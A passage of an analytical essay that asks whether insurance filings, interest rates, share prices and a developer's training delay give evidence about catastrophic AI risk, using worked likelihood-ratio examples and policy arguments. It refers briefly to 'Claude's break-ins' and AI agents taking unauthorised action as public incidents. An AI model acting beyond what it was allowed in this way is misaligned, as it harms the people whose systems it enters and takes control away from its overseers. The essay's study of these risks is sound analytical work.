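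Investors also failed to notice a system-wide danger before the banking crisis of 2007. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises when investors think default is more likely. *The Turner Review* (2009), a British regulator's report on the crisis, found that the prices of swaps on banks gave no warning of the scale of the problems (quoted in the blog Labour and Capital, 2009). The prices ranked banks by risk moderately well, and indicated, for example, that Northern Rock was riskier than others. But their overall level implied that risk was historically low. Bank share prices also gave no warning, and they encouraged managers to believe in their strategy of aggressive growth.

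Banks were among the most closely watched companies in the world, and their swaps would have paid out in the crisis. Markets would have neither advantage in pricing an AI catastrophe that left nobody to collect. The bank case is a single example, remembered because markets failed, so it can't show how often they miss such dangers. It does suggest that markets may be better at comparing companies than at judging a danger common to all of them. If so, a lack of market response would be stronger evidence against the claim that one developer is much riskier than its rivals than against the claim that the whole industry is dangerous.

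Even investors who notice the danger may not move prices in a recognisable direction. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, argues that people who worry about AI safety and people who are extremely optimistic about AI agree that the technology will be very powerful, which is the point that matters most to an investor. To an investor, he writes, the opposite of both views is that AI is a bubble. A boom in AI shares would be about as likely if investors thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction as if they thought it had none, so an observer can't infer from the boom which they believe.

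Interest rates have a similar problem. In the model by Maresca that Marginal Revolution quotes, transformative AI lowers yields only slightly at all maturities, even if people adopt AI very quickly. An observer who trusts this model should expect long-term rates to move little whether or not investors expect transformative AI.

### Many filings, one signal

When 20 insurers adopt an exclusion, the strength of the evidence depends on how independently they judged the risk. If each judged it independently, with the 90% and 70% chances used above, their exclusions together would raise the estimate from 10% to 94%. But if one insurer studied the risk and the other 19 were certain to copy it, the estimate would stay at the 12.5% reached after the first exclusion, because the copies would be equally likely whether the risk was high or low.

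Real insurers probably fall in between. If each of the other 19 had a 90% chance of copying the first and otherwise decided independently, all 20 exclusions would raise the estimate to about 17%. Most of the apparent strength of the evidence therefore comes from assuming that the insurers are independent.

An AIG spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Hindustan Times republished, that AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and that this is a "common practice across the industry". A company that adopts every standard form would have adopted this one whatever it thought of AI, so its filing has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The 2,369 filing records in force by the end of July are therefore close to a single signal that Verisk and the insurers it consulted wanted the option to exclude generative AI. Berkley's exclusion adds somewhat more, because Berkley used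 its own wording.

Several quiet markets also provide less evidence if they are quiet for the same reason. If share prices, bond yields and cyber insurance premiums were independent, seeing no response in any of them would lower the estimate from 10% to 6.2%. If none responded because the same investors and insurers had ignored the same reports, the estimate would fall only to 8.6%, the same as for one quiet market.

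Attaching an AI exclusion to a policy may soon be more informative than filing one. In October 2026 the insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer did so. An insurer that still attaches an exclusion risks losing customers brought by the world's largest broker. It would presumably take that risk less often if it thought the AI risk was small, so the exclusion has a higher likelihood ratio as evidence of concern.

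Verisk is also considering optional exclusions for other AI risks, including AI agents. A form that named agents would be better evidence about unauthorised action than the existing forms, which also cover image generators. But it would come after the Hugging Face breach, so it would be reactive.

### Costly action by someone who knows more

An action can be strong evidence if a well-informed person would rarely take it without good reason. For example, a developer's managers might postpone a new model 60% of the time when their own tests suggest a high risk, and 20% of the time otherwise. If the tests were always right, a postponement would be three times as likely when the risk is high, so it would raise an estimated 10% probability of high risk to 25%. If the same managers would publish a warning 95% of the time when the risk is high and 90% of the time when it is low, a warning would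 raise the estimate only to 10.5%.

The cost of a response matters because it discourages companies from pretending, but inside knowledge matters too, because uninformed people can make expensive mistakes. An investor who knows nothing about AI and sells all their shares has given up a lot, but an observer learns mostly about the investor from the sale.

Anthropic provided a real example in late November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security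 work, after earlier moving dozens of others. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

If the new model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, the six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion in revenue. A filing with a state regulator costs an insurer almost nothing by comparison. Anthropic also knows more about its models than any outsider does.

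Several things reduce the weight of this evidence. Claude's break-ins had been public for four months, so for unauthorised action by AI the delay was reactive under the definitions used here, even though Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and wanted to make its models harder to steal. A company that found so many flaws might pause to fix them even if it didn't think its models could cause a catastrophe. Amodei also used the announcement to call for laws that would bind his competitors, and a developer that calls for such laws gains credibility by acting first.

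The lack of similar delays elsewhere is weak evidence of safety. A developer only three months ahead of its rivals could lose half its lead by waiting six weeks. It may therefore keep going even if its managers are worried, particularly if they think a less careful company would take its place.

### What a decisive response would look like

No single likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as likely a response is when the risk is high as when it is low, makes evidence decisive. An observer who initially puts the probability of high risk at 10% needs a ratio of 9 to reach 50% and a ratio of 81 to reach 90%. Even if private actors always respond to a high risk, the same response must occur no more than about 11% of the time when the risk is low for the observer to reach 50%. The response must therefore be one that lawsuits, competition, imitation or a shortage of capital would rarely produce.

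For ordinary AI liability, a rise in premiums could count as evidence if it tracked each customer's use of frontier systems. For example, two accounting firms might buy $5 million of cover with the same wording, but the one that lets a frontier agent file its clients' tax returns might pay 40% more. If many insurers charged such a difference, and it grew with the number of returns the agent filed, a general change in the insurance market couldn't explain it. Part of the difference could still be a charge for uncertainty, so it would be stronger evidence if it lasted after insurers had several years of claims data.

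For severe incidents, insurers could refuse cover at any price to companies that run frontier agents, while still insuring similar companies that don't. An insurer may refuse to sell $5 billion of cover because it lacks the capital, but that wouldn't explain turning down a $500,000 premium for a $1 million policy. The insurer would have to fear that the annual chance of a full claim might be close to 50%, or have some other reason to avoid the customer, such as reputation. If many insurers refused independently, a reason peculiar to one of them would be a less likely explanation.

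If investors feared human extinction, long-term real interest rates could rise by about the annual probability they assigned to it. A large rise wouldn't be enough by itself, because American rates rose by about two percentage points in 2022 for other reasons. To count as evidence, the rise would have to occur in many countries while forecasts of growth, inflation and government borrowing stayed the same. Even then, it would establish what investors feared, but they could still be wrong.

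| Kind of harm | Decisive response | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary AI liability | Premiums for the same cover rise with a customer's use of frontier systems | Insurers filed optional exclusions; Marsh's public rate index doesn't separate customers by their use of AI |
| Severe incidents | Many insurers refuse even small policies at any price to companies that run frontier agents | Developers can't buy billions of dollars of cover, but insurers sell smaller AI policies and still cover AI-assisted attacks |
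| Catastrophe | Long-term real rates rise by about the feared annual chance of extinction, with no other cause | Yields fell by about ten basis points around model releases up to 2025; borrowing costs rose in 2026 for several possible reasons |

Developers' trouble buying insurance comes closest to a decisive response, but it mostly reflects the amount of insurance needed. The shortage of capacity Nick Studer described applies to every risk created by the boom in AI investment, presumably including data centres, which the broker Aon calls the insurance market's biggest opportunity ever. Insurers are plainly willing to take on AI-related risks, and they would probably be short of capacity even if frontier models were safe.

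The absence of large responses is also weak evidence of safety. A rise of two percentage points in real interest rates would be striking because such rises are rare, but they might be rare even when the risk is high.

### Should governments wait for markets?

Some people trust market signals because investors who act on a bad forecast lose money, while anyone can publish a forecast for free. Predictions about AI range from radical abundance to human extinction, so the Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) recommends looking at what people with "skin in the game" believe.

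Cowen used this argument against halting AI development in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023). He objected that pessimists wanted to stop a major technology based on very little confirmed research. He added that market prices did not reflect the risk of doom, and that investors were not demanding especially high extra returns for bearing risk.

Others think that waiting for proof can itself be dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before. It gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. The paper doesn't discuss insurance or market prices, but its argument applies to both. For example,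 an insurer that based its premiums on the shuttle's record would have charged the least just before the explosion.

Casper and colleagues are partly answering *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. It argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Bommasani and his co-authors set four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues call these milestones too vague to be workable. None of the milestones mentions market prices, and a high standard for scientific evidence doesn't require evidence from investors.

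Cowen trusts investors because they have money at stake. Casper and colleagues distrust some calls for more evidence for the same reason, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The article now states that several authors have unlisted affiliations and that the views are their own. Both positions are reasonable, because money gives people a reason to be accurate when they trade and a reason to play down risks when they argue against regulation. A company's decision about its own insurance is therefore better evidence than its testimony to a legislature.

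How much evidence a government needs also depends on the policy. Suppose a reporting rule would cost $100 million and prevent $10 billion in harm if the risk were high. The rule would be worth adopting if the chance of a high risk were above 1%. For a long halt to AI development that would cost $500 billion and prevent $1 trillion in harm if the risk were high, the chance would have to be above 50%. Exclusions would raise a 10% estimate to 12.5% and silence would lower it to 8.6%, so neither would change either decision. Silence would lower the estimate to 1% only if markets responded to about 91% of high risks.

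Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Developers may object to the burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take many of these steps.

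Such rules would also make markets more informative. If incident reports helped investors notice 90% of high risks instead of 30%, the absence of a market reaction would lower the estimate in the earlier example to 5.1%. If a government waited for markets to react before adopting the rules, investors would lack the information they need to react.

### What happens when governments watch prices

A price can become less informative once a government promises to act on it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, by Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, studies officials who use the prices of a troubled company's securities to decide whether to help it. Knowledge at Wharton calls the problem a "hall-of-mirrors" effect and uses Citibank as an example. Regulators want to see a very low price before they step in, but investors who expect them to step in may bid the price up, so that it no longer shows that the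 bank needs help.

AI insurance could develop the same problem. Some industry officials want the American government to provide a backstop by paying for AI liabilities above a certain size. If insurers expected the government to step in whenever premiums rose sharply, they could charge less for the largest risks, and premiums would stay low even if insurers thought those risks were growing.

A fall in AI share prices could also exaggerate investors' fear of the technology itself. If investors expected such a fall to bring a ban on new models, they might sell more once it began, because the ban would reduce profits.

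Traders may also act less on what they know. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) models traders who dislike uncertainty and benefit when officials correct problems using information that prices don't contain. This protection lets them trade more boldly, which makes prices more informative. If officials rely more heavily on prices, traders lose some of this protection and trade less, which makes prices less informative. Bond and colleagues similarly find that market information and officials' own information complement each other. An AI regulator with its own test results and incident reports could therefore learn more from share prices than one that had only the prices.
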